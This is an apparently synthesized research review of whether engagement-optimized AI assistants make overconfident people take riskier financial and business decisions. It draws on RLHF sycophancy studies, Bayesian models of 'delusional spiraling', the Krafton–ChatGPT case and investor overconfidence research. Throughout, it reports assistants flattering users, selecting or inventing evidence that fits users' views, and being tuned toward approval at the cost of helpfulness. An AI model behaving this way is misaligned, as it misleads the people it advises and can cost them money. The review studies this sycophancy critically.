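# Do engagement-optimized AI tools push overconfident decision makers toward riskier behavior?

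## The question and its terms

An AI assistant is a chatbot built on a large language model that answers questions and gives advice. Companies train assistants partly on users' reactions, and choose between versions partly by how much people like and use them. Researchers suspect that this encourages sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or favor the views they already hold. If so, people who already overrate their own judgment may be the most vulnerable, and might take larger risks with money or in business after an assistant agrees with them.

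One well-documented case comes from a Delaware court. In 2021 the South Korean game publisher Krafton bought the California studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue passed certain targets. By May 2025 Krafton was forecasting that a new game would trigger a further payment of about $192 million. Vice Chancellor Will recounts in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026) that Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, was by then convinced the contract was a bad deal and was considering firing the studio's three leaders. A senior colleague warned that Krafton would probably still owe the payment and might face a lawsuit. Kim turned to ChatGPT, which first answered that the payment would be "difficult to cancel." Asked what to do if talks failed, ChatGPT drew up a strategy that included locking down the studio's publishing rights and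 preparing materials for a legal defense. Krafton followed most of it, fired the three leaders, and lost the first phase of the resulting lawsuit in March 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported on July 1 that a settlement had ended the litigation.

It is unclear whether ChatGPT talked Kim into seizing the studio. Its first answer went against what Kim wanted, and Kim might have done so without any chatbot. Kim also deleted that first conversation, so nobody can check how warm or critical it was. Stories about founders are also inconsistent. Futurism describes a user who told ChatGPT about a plan to quit a job for a poor business idea, and ChatGPT advised against quitting. But when Futurism's own reporters proposed a service for peeling other people's oranges, ChatGPT called it "such a quirky and fun idea!"

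### Overconfidence

Overconfidence is confidence in one's knowledge, skill or rank beyond what performance justifies. Measuring it takes two numbers, what a person believes and how that person actually did, because someone who is very sure and usually right is not overconfident. The psychologist Don Moore and the economist Paul Healy sorted the research into three forms. The examples are those of Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*:

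- Overestimation is thinking one's own performance is better than it is. A student believes he answered five of ten quiz questions correctly, and he got three.
- Overplacement is thinking one ranks higher among others than one does. A student guesses that her score is the best in the class, and half the class did better.
- Overprecision is being too sure of an estimate. People give ranges that they think have a 90% chance of holding the right answer, and the ranges hold it less than 50% of the time.

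A person can show one form of overconfidence and the reverse of another. Moore and Healy had 82 students take 18 ten-question quizzes and paid them for accurate guesses about their own and other people's scores. The students overestimated their scores on the hard quizzes, where they averaged 0.71 correct answers and thought they had 1.50. They underestimated their scores on the easy quizzes, where they averaged 8.86 and thought they had 8.64. The pattern reverses for placement, which is how people rank themselves against others. People tend to think they did worse than others on hard tasks and better on easy ones.

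Moore and Healy propose that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so their guesses about both are pulled toward what they expected beforehand, especially their guesses about others. For example, someone might expect to score five on a quiz, find it very hard, and score one. She might then guess two for herself and three for everyone else, which overestimates her own score but ranks her below average. Collins's *Overconfidence* describes a similar pattern in market entry, where people overrated themselves relative to others when the market looked easy, and too few entered when it looked hard.

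Whether a user counts as overconfident depends on the form of overconfidence and the task, which makes it hard to sort users into "overconfident" and "not overconfident" and compare an assistant's effect on each group. The usual shortcut is to ask people how sure they are of a particular answer, but this makes the problem worse because it mixes overestimation with overprecision. If someone is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur and not a precious stone, their excess confidence counts as both.

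### Risk, excessive risk and trading

Risk taking means choosing options with a wider spread of outcomes. For an investor, the usual measures are volatility (how much the portfolio's value swings), leverage (how much of it was bought with borrowed money), concentration in a few holdings, and the size of a single bet. An investor can score high on any of these without having made a mistake.

Excessive risk is the risk a person takes beyond what they would choose with accurate beliefs and the same preferences. Suppose a saver with $100,000 would put $20,000 into a friend's company if she knew it had a one-in-ten chance of success, but puts in $60,000 because she believes the chance is one in three. The extra $40,000 is excessive. Another saver who knows the true odds and enjoys a gamble might also put in $60,000, and none of that would be excessive. Because both invest the same amount, a researcher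 needs to know what each believed and how much risk each was willing to bear to tell them apart.

An assistant can therefore lead someone to take more risk and still do some good. A saver who holds only cash because he badly overestimates the danger of a broad stock fund may move into the fund after a conversation and end up closer to what he would choose if he judged the risk accurately. To show harm, a study that finds users taking more risk still has to show that their beliefs became less accurate.

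Frequent trading is also distinct from risk-taking. Its usual measure is turnover, the share of a portfolio that an investor buys and sells in a given period. An investor who swaps one broad index fund for a near-identical one every month has high turnover, but her risk hardly changes. A founder who puts her savings into one company and never sells takes a great deal of risk with almost no turnover. Trading can lose investors money without adding risk, because each trade has a cost and, in Collins's summary of the research, higher returns do not make up for those costs. Much of the classic evidence on overconfident investors concerns turnover, so it is weaker evidence about risk than its frequent citation suggests.

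### How users' reactions shape an assistant

An assistant is engagement-optimized if its maker trains, tunes or selects it so that users rate it higher, use it longer or return more often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, describes the two stages at which this happens.

During training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring answers. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and also whether users like them, judged partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Before release, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and compares their ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use with those for the existing model. OpenAI may never release a version that users dislike,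 however accurate it is.

Many of the reward signals come from comparisons. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick one, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts those picks. In the standard version, the probability that raters pick answer A over answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is the score. If A scores one point higher than B, that probability is about 73%.

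In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze how training changes a model's answers when raters lean toward agreement. In their idealized model of training, the original probability of each answer is multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the company optimizes, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose a model initially endorses a user's mistaken belief half the time, and every endorsement scores one point more than a correction. After training, the model endorses the mistake 73% of the time at β = 1 and 88% at β = 2. Even a mild preference for agreement among raters can therefore make a model endorse mistakes much more often.

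Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreeing with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and used publicly available reward models to score replies that agreed and replies that corrected the user. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others, so stronger optimization does not always lead to more agreement. They also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who asked the question rates the answer, as with a thumbs-up button, because someone who holds the mistaken belief will tend to mark down the correction.

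In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta assistant with a reward based on heart reactions, which users leave on about one message in a thousand. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to return the following week. In a live test, the version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them than the baseline. Its tone also became more positive and "bubbly," and its helpfulness score fell.

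A cheerful tone is not the same as agreement, though. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), which describes tuning a chatbot to keep its users, addresses agreement more directly. An objective that rewarded only user agreement recovered 95% of the gain in retention. That gain was a forecast, and the study did not count how many people came back.

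### Agreement in substance and in tone

LaMontagne reports in *AI Sycophancy* that researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy distinguish "numerical" sycophancy, where the model shifts its answer away from the facts and toward the user's belief, from "verbal" sycophancy, which is flattery, reassurance and tone. Slightly broader terms suit advice that contains no numbers. Substantive agreement concerns which facts and arguments the assistant offers, while verbal agreement concerns how it phrases them and how much praise it adds.

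Flattery and one-sided information don't always occur together. Suppose an investor wants to put most of his savings into one stock. An AI tool might warmly compliment his research and then explain clearly how concentrated holdings go wrong. Or it might give him a dry list of five reasons the stock could rise and no reasons it could fall. The list is more harmful than the compliment because it leaves him thinking he knows more than he does.

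Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured two kinds of agreement, favoring arguments for the user's side and flattery, in thousands of conversations about 30 kinds of decision. The assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's initial leaning than one that opposed it. It was also more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. The two kinds of agreement seem to occur together in ordinary use, so researchers have to vary them separately to find out which one matters.

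Some agreement contains no endorsement, so a count of compliments would miss it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) codes one form of this as implicit affirmation, in which the adviser builds on what the user means to do. ChatGPT's strategy for Krafton looks like an example, because it offered Kim a way to carry out the takeover.

### Four links

*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) states the worry as a single chain: constant uncritical praise gives people an inflated view of their abilities, and they go on to underestimate risks. The passage is an argument and not a test. Taken apart, the claim has four links:

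1. Optimizing for users' approval or engagement makes assistants more agreeable.
2. Agreement makes users more confident.
3. Greater confidence makes them take more risk.
4. The effect is larger in people who were overconfident to begin with.

Any of these can fail while the others hold, and recent experiments have produced mixed results. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people who worked with an unmodified chatbot became 5.4 points more confident between the first round and the third. The proposed explanation is that an agreeable assistant supplies examples that fit the user's hypothesis, which would make even a perfectly rational person more confident in it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, however, participants rated the chatbot as more sycophantic than human advisers but were no more confident in their decisions after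 its advice than after human advice (82.7 on average, against 83.4).

Confidence can also rise without choices becoming more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used an assistant became more confident in their decisions, but those who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than similar people who had no assistant. Users were also more accurate on questions with a correct answer, so some of their added confidence was justified.

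The claim that overconfident people respond more strongly is about an interaction effect, meaning that a treatment changes one group more than another. If an AI tool's agreement adds five percentage points to everyone's stock holdings, overconfident investors may still end up with the riskiest portfolios because they started with them, but that would not support the claim. The effect could even be smaller for them, since a person who is already nearly certain has little room to become more so.

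No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain:

| Evidence | What it can inform | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of assistants without users | How agreeable assistants are, and whether optimization makes them more so | Any effect on people |
| Experiments on users | Whether agreement changes confidence or choices | Large real stakes, and a measure of overconfidence taken beforehand |
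| Records of investors and executives | Whether confident people take more risk | An AI assistant |
| Trading-app records | Whether engagement features change what customers do with money | Agreement with the user's own view |
| Field data on people who use AI | Whether users take more risk than non-users | How agreeable the assistant was, and why those people chose to use it |

The MIT project comes closer than most to combining these. As LaMontagne describes the plan, the researchers will ask people about their starting confidence and then vary numerical and verbal sycophancy separately. Starting confidence can show overconfidence only when compared with actual performance. LaMontagne mentions changes in opinion and the quality of decisions as outcomes, but not people risking their own money.

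Trading apps such as Robinhood are the nearest precedent, because their makers also designed them to encourage use, and brokerage records show what customers then did with real money. The analogy has an important weakness, because trading apps prompt people to act, while AI assistants also give them information that may dissuade them from a bad idea.

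## Models of how agreement could raise confidence and risk

Economists have a standard rule for how much of a person's savings to put into a risky investment. It keeps what the person believes separate from how much risk they are willing to bear, which makes it useful for working out what overconfidence costs. Robert Merton and Paul Samuelson worked out versions of the rule in 1969. Johns Hopkins University's *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)* derives it for an investor who can choose between one risky asset and one safe one:

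s = φ / (ρσ²)

- s is the share of savings that goes into the risky asset.
- φ is the expected excess return, meaning how much more the investor expects the risky asset to earn than the safe one.
- ρ is risk aversion. A higher number means the investor needs more reward to accept the same risk.
- σ² is the variance of the risky return, which is the square of its volatility σ.

### From mistaken beliefs to excessive risk

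Suppose a stock fund earns 6% a year more than a savings account on average, with a volatility of 20%, and an investor has a risk aversion of 3. The best share of her money to put in the fund is 0.06 / (3 × 0.20²), or 50%. If she thinks volatility is only 16%, she would put in 78%. If she also expects the fund to earn 8% more than the savings account, she would put in 104%, which means borrowing to invest more than she has.

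The certainty-equivalent gain, sφ − ρs²σ²/2, which the rule maximizes, shows what these mistakes cost the investor. It is the guaranteed extra return that the investor would accept in place of the risky holding.

| What she believes | Share in stocks | Gain she thinks she gets | Gain under the true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess return 6%, volatility 20% (true) | 50% | 1.5% a year | 1.5% a year |
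| Excess return 6%, volatility 16% | 78% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Excess return 8%, volatility 16% | 104% | 4.2% | −0.3% |

With savings of $100,000, she thinks the last portfolio is worth a guaranteed $4,200 a year to her, but she would be better off with no stocks. The loss grows with the square of the distance from the best stock allocation, so the second mistake costs nearly three times as much as the first.

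Overprecision makes an investor perceive less volatility. Christoph Merkle defined it this way in a 2011 study of private investors, summarized by CXO Advisory. Overplacement and overestimation raise the expected return, because an investor who overrates her skill or her past returns will expect too much of her next pick. All three are mistaken beliefs, so they don't change risk aversion, which is a preference. An assistant might conceivably also make someone less risk-averse, but the models below cover only changes in beliefs.

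More confidence does not always mean more risk. An investor who is sure that stocks will do worse than cash should own none, and becoming surer changes nothing unless she starts betting on a fall. A cautious investor who is convinced that volatility is 30% will hold only 22% in stocks, and an assistant that agrees with her will help keep her at that level. Holding so little costs her about as much as holding 78% would.

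The rule also assumes that the investor has no wages and faces no risk except from the investment. It fits founders badly because their salary and savings often depend on the same company. The rule also covers only how much people hold and leaves out how often they trade. Daniel and Hirshleifer (2016), in *Overconfident Investors, Predictable Returns, and Excessive Trading*, note that investors trade aggressively even when this brings high risk and low net returns.

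### Evidence chosen to fit the user's view

Under Bayes' rule, a rational person revises a belief by multiplying her starting odds by how much more likely the new evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. If a piece of good news is twice as likely to come from a healthy company as from a failing one, hearing it should double her odds that the company is healthy. But if she searched for good news because she already liked the company, doubling her odds would be a mistake, because she would probably have found some even if the company were failing.

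*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by the Princeton researchers Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, models this mistake. A user sees some initial data, picks a hypothesis, choosing each with the probability she assigns it, and tells the assistant. An impartial assistant ignores her hypothesis and supplies examples from the real world, so over time she comes to favor the truth, or whichever of her hypotheses is closest to it. A sycophantic assistant supplies examples that would be typical if her hypothesis were true, and she treats them as independent evidence.

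In the model, the examples carry no information about the world, so beliefs averaged over many users do not change. But each user who sticks with a hypothesis becomes more and more certain of it.

For example, suppose 100 people each think there is a 60% chance that a market is growing. Sixty of them tell the assistant that it is growing, and forty that it is shrinking. News is good 70% of the time in a growing market and 30% of the time in a shrinking one. The assistant shows each person ten news items, seven of which fit what that person said. Afterward, the sixty are 98% sure that the market is growing and the forty are 95% sure that it is shrinking. The average belief in growth is still about 60%, and it would be the same whatever the market was doing. People become more confident here because they mistake the assistant's examples for a fair sample, even though nobody engages in wishful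 thinking.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might get 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which rules it out.

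| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, round 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. About 6% of its users found the rule, yet their confidence rose on average. In a fifth group, the chatbot praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about which sequences to show, and 11.8% found the rule. These participants did no worse than those with the default chatbot, which fits the view that the choice of examples matters more than the tone.

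Some of these comparisons are weak. The difference in discovery rates between people who saw sequences that fitted their guess and people who saw sequences that contradicted it could easily be chance. In the random group, 16% of people never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the group that saw confirming sequences, and they may have differed from those who did. No group worked without a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how confident people would have become on their own. The puzzle also took only about five minutes and put none of the participants' money at risk.

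### False certainty in a long conversation

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model what happens when the user's opinion keeps changing and the assistant keeps following it. Their simulated user starts out 50% sure of a claim. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure that the claim is false, she says so with a probability of 70%.
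2. The assistant privately collects two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth.
3. The assistant reports one fact. With probability π it gives whichever answer best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to make one up. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π and counted how many users ever became 99% sure of the wrong answer. With an impartial assistant, almost none did. The rate was higher at π = 0.1 and reached 50% at π = 1, where users became certain of whatever they had said first. An assistant that made up facts at random also misled users, but less often, because its errors did not follow the user's opinion. As a rough guide to real assistants, the paper cites tests that put π at 50–70%.

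When the assistant could report only true facts, fewer users became certain of the wrong answer, but the rate still rose with π because the assistant could choose which facts to report. A fact picked at random supports the wrong answer 40% of the time. If the user leans toward the wrong answer and the assistant looks for a fact to support her, it will find one among its two facts 64% of the time. She needs only twelve more misleading facts than accurate ones to go from 50% to 99% sure of the wrong answer.

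These users calculate perfectly, but they wrongly believe that the assistant is impartial. Chandra and colleagues also simulated informed users, who know how a sycophantic assistant chooses its answers and estimate π as the conversation goes on. Far fewer of them became certain of the wrong answer, but the rate was still above the impartial baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. It fell at higher values of π because constant agreement is easy to notice. Selected true statements misled informed users more than invented ones did, probably because they are harder to detect.

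Agreement can make an "ideal" reasoner spiral into false certainty, but only a naive one does so often. When an ideal reasoner with correct assumptions is 99% sure of something, she is right at least 99% of the time. If she starts at 50%, she can therefore become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible.

Later work has extended the model and looked for the same loop in real conversations. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) treats a liking for flattery and the repetition of one's own views as separate forces, and describes two stable states of belief, one of them delusional. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyzes chat logs of people with delusions and finds that a statistical model in which the user and the chatbot influence each other fits the logs better than one in which only the user influences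 the chatbot. Because of this sample, the study cannot show how often ordinary users get caught in such a loop.

### Users who expect agreement

Conlon and Schwardmann offer a model in which users know that assistants take their side and correct for it. The assistant has its own honest estimate, but shifts it by an amount β toward whatever the user already thinks. A user who expects a shift of β̄ subtracts it, then averages what is left with her own view, giving the advice a weight of w. For two users who lean in opposite directions, the gap between their choices changes by:

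w × [2(β − β̄) − initial gap]

If the assistant agrees exactly as much as users expect, β − β̄ is zero and the gap shrinks. Only unexpected agreement counteracts the shrinking. Naive users underestimate the shift, so more of the agreement is unexpected to them.

Suppose one investor expects an excess return of 10% and another expects 2%. The assistant's honest estimate is 6%, but it tells the optimist 7% and the pessimist 5%. Each investor gives equal weight to the advice and to her own view. If they expect the shift, they correct the advice back to 6% and end up at 8% and 4%. If they are naive and take the advice at face value, they end up at 8.5% and 3.5%. Even the naive investors move closer together, and the optimist takes less risk than before. They would move apart only if the assistant told the optimist more than 10% and the pessimist less than 2%.

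This fits the convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann found in their experiment, which was weaker among people who used AI less often and may have been more naive. However, people in this model act only on their best estimate, whereas under the portfolio rule, feeling more certain also lowers the volatility an investor perceives. Two investors could therefore come to agree about returns and both buy more stock.

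The same reasoning applies when the assistant gives arguments instead of a number. Suppose an investor thinks a company's new product has a 60% chance of succeeding. The assistant gives her five arguments that it will succeed and three that it will fail, close to the average ratio in Conlon and Schwardmann's conversations. Assume that if she takes the arguments at face value, each one for success doubles her odds and each one against halves them.

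A naive investor multiplies her odds by four and becomes 86% sure. An investor who discounts the advice knows that a pessimist would have heard five arguments for failure and three for success. She subtracts the two-argument advantage she expected, which leaves her at 60%. The difference matters whenever the assistant departs from the usual mix:

| Arguments for and against | Naive investor | Investor who expects two extra arguments for her side |
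|---|---|---|
| 5 for, 3 against | 86% | 60% |
| 4 for, 4 against | 60% | 27% |
| 7 for, 1 against | 99% | 96% |

The investor who discounts the tool's agreement doubts the product after an even-handed answer, because she expected more support. But an unusually agreeable answer persuades her almost as much as it persuades the naive investor.

The portfolio rule converts these beliefs into the share of savings to invest. Suppose the company's stock will earn 20 percentage points more than savings if the product succeeds and 15 points less if it fails, on top of an ordinary volatility of 40%. With a risk aversion of 3, an investor who is 60% sure of success should put 11% of her savings into the stock. The naive investor, now 86% sure, puts in 29%. If 60% was the right figure, investing 29% instead of 11% turns a certainty-equivalent gain of 0.3% a year into a loss of 0.6%.

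Real users probably fall between the two. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who notice that ChatGPT agrees too readily, attribute this to training or a business decision, and in some cases limit their use to practical tasks. But noticing does not always protect them. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected the chatbot of sycophancy but kept spiraling.

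### Predictions for overconfident users

The models make several predictions about overconfident people, and some of them pull in opposite directions.

| Prediction | Does it depend on the user being naive? |
|---|---|
| Overconfident people with an optimistic view take more risk before they ask for any advice | No |
| Agreement makes optimistic users take more risk and cautious users take less | Yes, unless the assistant agrees more than they expect |
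| Agreement changes the portfolios of very confident users by fewer percentage points | Yes |
| Very confident users who are wrong reach near-certainty sooner | Mostly: informed users rarely get there |
| People who are too sure of their own estimates give less weight to all advice, good or bad | No |
| Overconfident people trust an assistant more because it agrees with them | Yes, since they mistake agreement for accuracy |

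Agreement could move overconfident people less than others. Suppose a second investor has the same information about the new product but is 90% sure that it will succeed. She hears the same five arguments for and three against, takes them at face value, and becomes 97% sure. Her share in the stock rises from 32% to 39%, an increase of 7 percentage points, compared with 18 for the investor who started at 60%. Researchers who measured only portfolio shares would conclude that agreement has less effect on overconfident people.

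But the harm to the two investors is about the same. Given the true 60% chance, the extra stock costs the overconfident investor the equivalent of about 1.0% a year and the other investor 0.9%. Each increase costs more when someone already holds too much stock. Whether overconfident people are more vulnerable can therefore depend on whether researchers measure the change in risk or the resulting harm.

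In a long conversation, a user who starts out confident in a wrong answer also needs less misleading evidence to become almost certain of it. In the model of Chandra and colleagues, a user who begins 90% sure of the wrong answer needs six more misleading facts than accurate ones to reach 99%, half as many as a user who begins at 50%. The more confident user also states the wrong opinion more often from the start, so a sycophantic assistant supports it more consistently.

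Overprecision has the opposite effect, because people who are too sure of their own estimates listen less. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, someone who considers her own estimate exactly as reliable as the assistant's gives the advice a weight of 50%. If she thinks her typical error is half as large as it really is, the weight drops to about 20%. The optimist who expected 10% and heard 7% would then settle on 9.4% instead of 8.5%. She stays too optimistic mainly because she gives too little weight to a useful correction, not because the assistant flattered her. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among South Korean employees choosing pension portfolios. Those who wrongly thought their own portfolio was superior moved less toward the AI's recommendation. This is only a correlation, and the recommendations did not depend on what the employees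 already believed.

Overconfident people may also put more trust in an assistant that agrees with them and less in one that corrects them. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) cites work by Gentzkow and colleagues on people who judge a source by how well it matches their own reasoning. If that reasoning is even slightly biased, they come to trust like-minded sources too much.

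In Cheng and Reshidi's own theory, users' checking habits can encourage a company to make its assistant agree with them. The company wants the assistant to look as reliable on the user's topic as advertised. If users check every answer equally often, the company does best by exaggerating the answers, because a well-informed source gives bolder ones. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by moving some answers toward what users already believe. This holds even though users in the model know the company's policy. An overconfident person who questions only the answers that contradict her would give the company this incentive, but the theory takes checking habits as given, so it does not show that overconfident people check this way.

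## Overconfidence in the records of investors and executives

Economists have spent decades testing whether overconfident people take more risk, using brokerage accounts, executives' stock options and laboratory games. None of this work involved AI assistants, so it bears only on the third link in the chain, from confidence to risk. Much of it measures trading rather than risk, and several of the best-known studies infer overconfidence rather than measure it directly.

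### Households at a discount broker

*Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) studied 66,465 households with accounts at a large US discount broker from 1991 to 1996. Each year, the average household turned over 75% of its stock portfolio and earned 16.4%, while the market returned 17.9%. The households that traded most earned 11.4%. At those rates, $10,000 would grow in six years to about $19,100 for the most active traders and $26,900 at the market return.

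Barber and Odean argue that overconfidence can explain why people trade so much at such a cost. But brokerage accounts contain no information about what the households believed. They do contain some evidence about risk, since the average household favored small companies and "high-beta" stocks, which tend to swing more than the market as a whole. But an average doesn't show that the more confident households held the riskier stocks.

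A year later, the same economists used gender as a stand-in for overconfidence in *Boys will be Boys* (Barber and Odean, 2001). Psychologists had found that men are more overconfident than women in areas such as finance, so if overconfidence causes trading, men should trade more. In the accounts of more than 35,000 households, men traded 45% more than women. Trading lowered men's net returns by 2.65 percentage points a year and women's by 1.72 points. Men also tended to hold stock in smaller companies with higher market risk, according to *Overconfidence Defrauds Investors, Study Finds*, a UC Davis press release about an early version of the research.

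Gender is a weak stand-in for overconfidence because men and women differ in other ways that could affect trading. In part of the same sample, 62.5% of men and 47.8% of women reported good or extensive investment experience. Some of the men may have exaggerated, but experienced people may also trade more for reasons other than overconfidence. Grinblatt and Keloharju (2009), in *Sensation Seeking, Overconfidence, and Trading Activity*, suggest that men may also trade more because they enjoy the thrill. They note that men tend to rate themselves more highly than women do, despite similar test results, but that studies disagree about whether men are more prone to overprecision. Gender may therefore reflect inflated self-ratings but not overprecision.

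### Studies that measured investors' confidence

Glaser and Weber (2007), in *Overconfidence and Trading Volume*, asked about 3,000 customers of an online broker to fill in a questionnaire, and compared the answers of 215 of them with their trades. Investors who thought they had above-average skill or past returns, but whose returns had not been above average, traded more. Investors who gave ranges that were too narrow for their estimates did not trade more.

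The second result counts against the many economic models that attribute heavy trading to overprecision. But Grinblatt and Keloharju cite a laboratory experiment by Deaves, Lüders and Luo in which people with narrower ranges did trade more. The questionnaire results could also be skewed, because investors who had traded heavily and lost money may have been too embarrassed to reply.

If the form of overconfidence matters, the kind of agreement an AI assistant offers also matters. Praise for an investor's skill would encourage overplacement, the form associated with more trading. One-sided evidence about a stock would mainly encourage overprecision, or too much certainty in a forecast, which has predicted trading less reliably. Both findings concern trading volume, though, which does not measure risk.

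Grinblatt and Keloharju avoided the problem of people choosing whether to answer by using a test that Finnish men have to take. Around the start of compulsory military service, usually at age 19 or 20, recruits answer 218 agree-or-disagree questions. Thirty of these are used to calculate a self-confidence score from 1 to 9. A high scorer "views himself at least as intelligent as others" and does not worry much about criticism. They matched the scores with tax returns, driving records and a register of every stock trade by Finnish households between July 1997 and November 2002.

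Some of these men had good reason to be confident. Those with higher confidence scores also tended to do better on the army's intelligence test, and later earned more and were more likely to be married and employed. Grinblatt and Keloharju therefore estimated how confident each man should have been, given his abilities and later success, and treated the difference between his actual score and that estimate as overconfidence. They measured sensation seeking, the desire for new and intense experiences, by counting speeding tickets. In Finland, fines for serious speeding rise with income, and one wealthy businessman had to pay €170,000 for driving at 80 km/h in a 40 km/h zone.

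The results for men, after adjusting for income, wealth, age and the number of stocks they owned, were:

| | Change in number of trades | Change in turnover |
|---|---|---|
| One more point of overconfidence | +4% | No clear effect (estimate +1%) |
| One more speeding ticket | +7% | +9% |

Overconfident men were also slightly more likely to trade at all. But the effects are small. A man whose adjusted score was four points higher than another's would make only about 16% more trades. Sensation seeking predicted turnover better than overconfidence did, and the two traits were almost unrelated.

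The main strength of this study is that the army measured most of the investors' confidence years before they traded, so good returns cannot have produced their high scores. The delay also makes the measure noisy, because people change after the age of 20, and this may hide part of the effect. To adjust for success, the study removes the part of confidence that income predicts. If confidence itself helps men earn more, this adjustment also removes some of what the study was meant to measure.

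The study provides little evidence about risk, partly because it measures trading. Grinblatt and Keloharju also compared men who owned the same number of stocks. That makes sense in a study of trading, but it leaves out one of the main ways an overconfident investor might take more risk, putting everything into one or two companies.

### Executives who hold on to their options

Research on executives bears more directly on risk. A stock option lets an executive buy company shares at a fixed price for a set period, typically ten years. If the fixed price is $30 and the shares now trade at $50, the executive can buy shares, sell them immediately, and invest the $20 profit per share elsewhere. Most executives have good reason to do this fairly early, because their wealth and careers already depend heavily on the company, and the profit could disappear if the shares fall.

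Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, infer that chief executives who keep waiting are overconfident, because they seem to expect the shares to go on rising under their leadership. To decide how long is too long, they used a model of an executive with a risk aversion of 3 and about two-thirds of his wealth in company shares. He should use at least part of an option by its fifth year if the share price is more than 67% above the fixed price. They applied this test and two others to chief executives of 477 large US companies between 1980 and 1994:

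| Behavior that counts as overconfident | Chief executives it identified |
|---|---|
| At least twice, failing to use any of an option by its fifth year when the shares were more than 67% above the fixed price | 58 of 113 |
| Keeping any option until its last year | 85 of 661 |
| Buying more company shares than he sold in most of his first five years in the data | 97 of 158 |

The share of executives who count as overconfident ranges from 13% to 61% across the tests, though the tests apply to different groups. The first two tests agree moderately with each other, and the third agrees only weakly with either. The tests detect executives who expect too much, but may miss those whose forecast ranges are too narrow. Such an executive will underestimate how much the share price might move, which makes an option seem less valuable and gives him a reason to exercise it sooner.

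### Investment and acquisitions

In Malmendier and Tate's model, a rational chief executive invests until the last dollar spent returns a dollar. One who overestimates returns by 25% will accept a project that returns only 80 cents per dollar spent, because he thinks it will return a dollar. But he also believes investors undervalue the company, so he dislikes raising money by selling new shares. As a result, he spends freely when the company has cash and holds back when it would have to sell shares.

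The data fit this pattern. When a company's cash flow rose by a dollar, executives who failed the 67% test increased investment by about 23 cents more than their peers did. Using the test based on an option's last year, Malmendier and Tate found a clear effect only in the fifth of companies that depended most on selling shares, where the difference was about 50 cents. This is evidence that overconfidence distorts investment, but not necessarily that it increases risk. In a variant of the model, an executive who overrates the company's existing business more than its new projects will invest too little.

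Acquisitions are a more direct example of a large bet. Malmendier and Tate (2007) found in *Who Makes Acquisitions?* that overconfident chief executives had 65% higher odds of making one. If an ordinary chief executive had a 10% chance of buying a company in a given year, an overconfident one would have about a 15% chance. The difference was largest when the company could pay without outside financing and when the target was in a different line of business from the buyer.

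Investors also liked these deals less. Over the three days around an announcement, the buyer's shares lost 0.90% on average when the chief executive was overconfident and 0.12% otherwise. For a company worth $5 billion, those losses are $45 million and $6 million. The fall in the share price reflects what investors expected at the time, so it is only a rough guide to how the mergers turned out.

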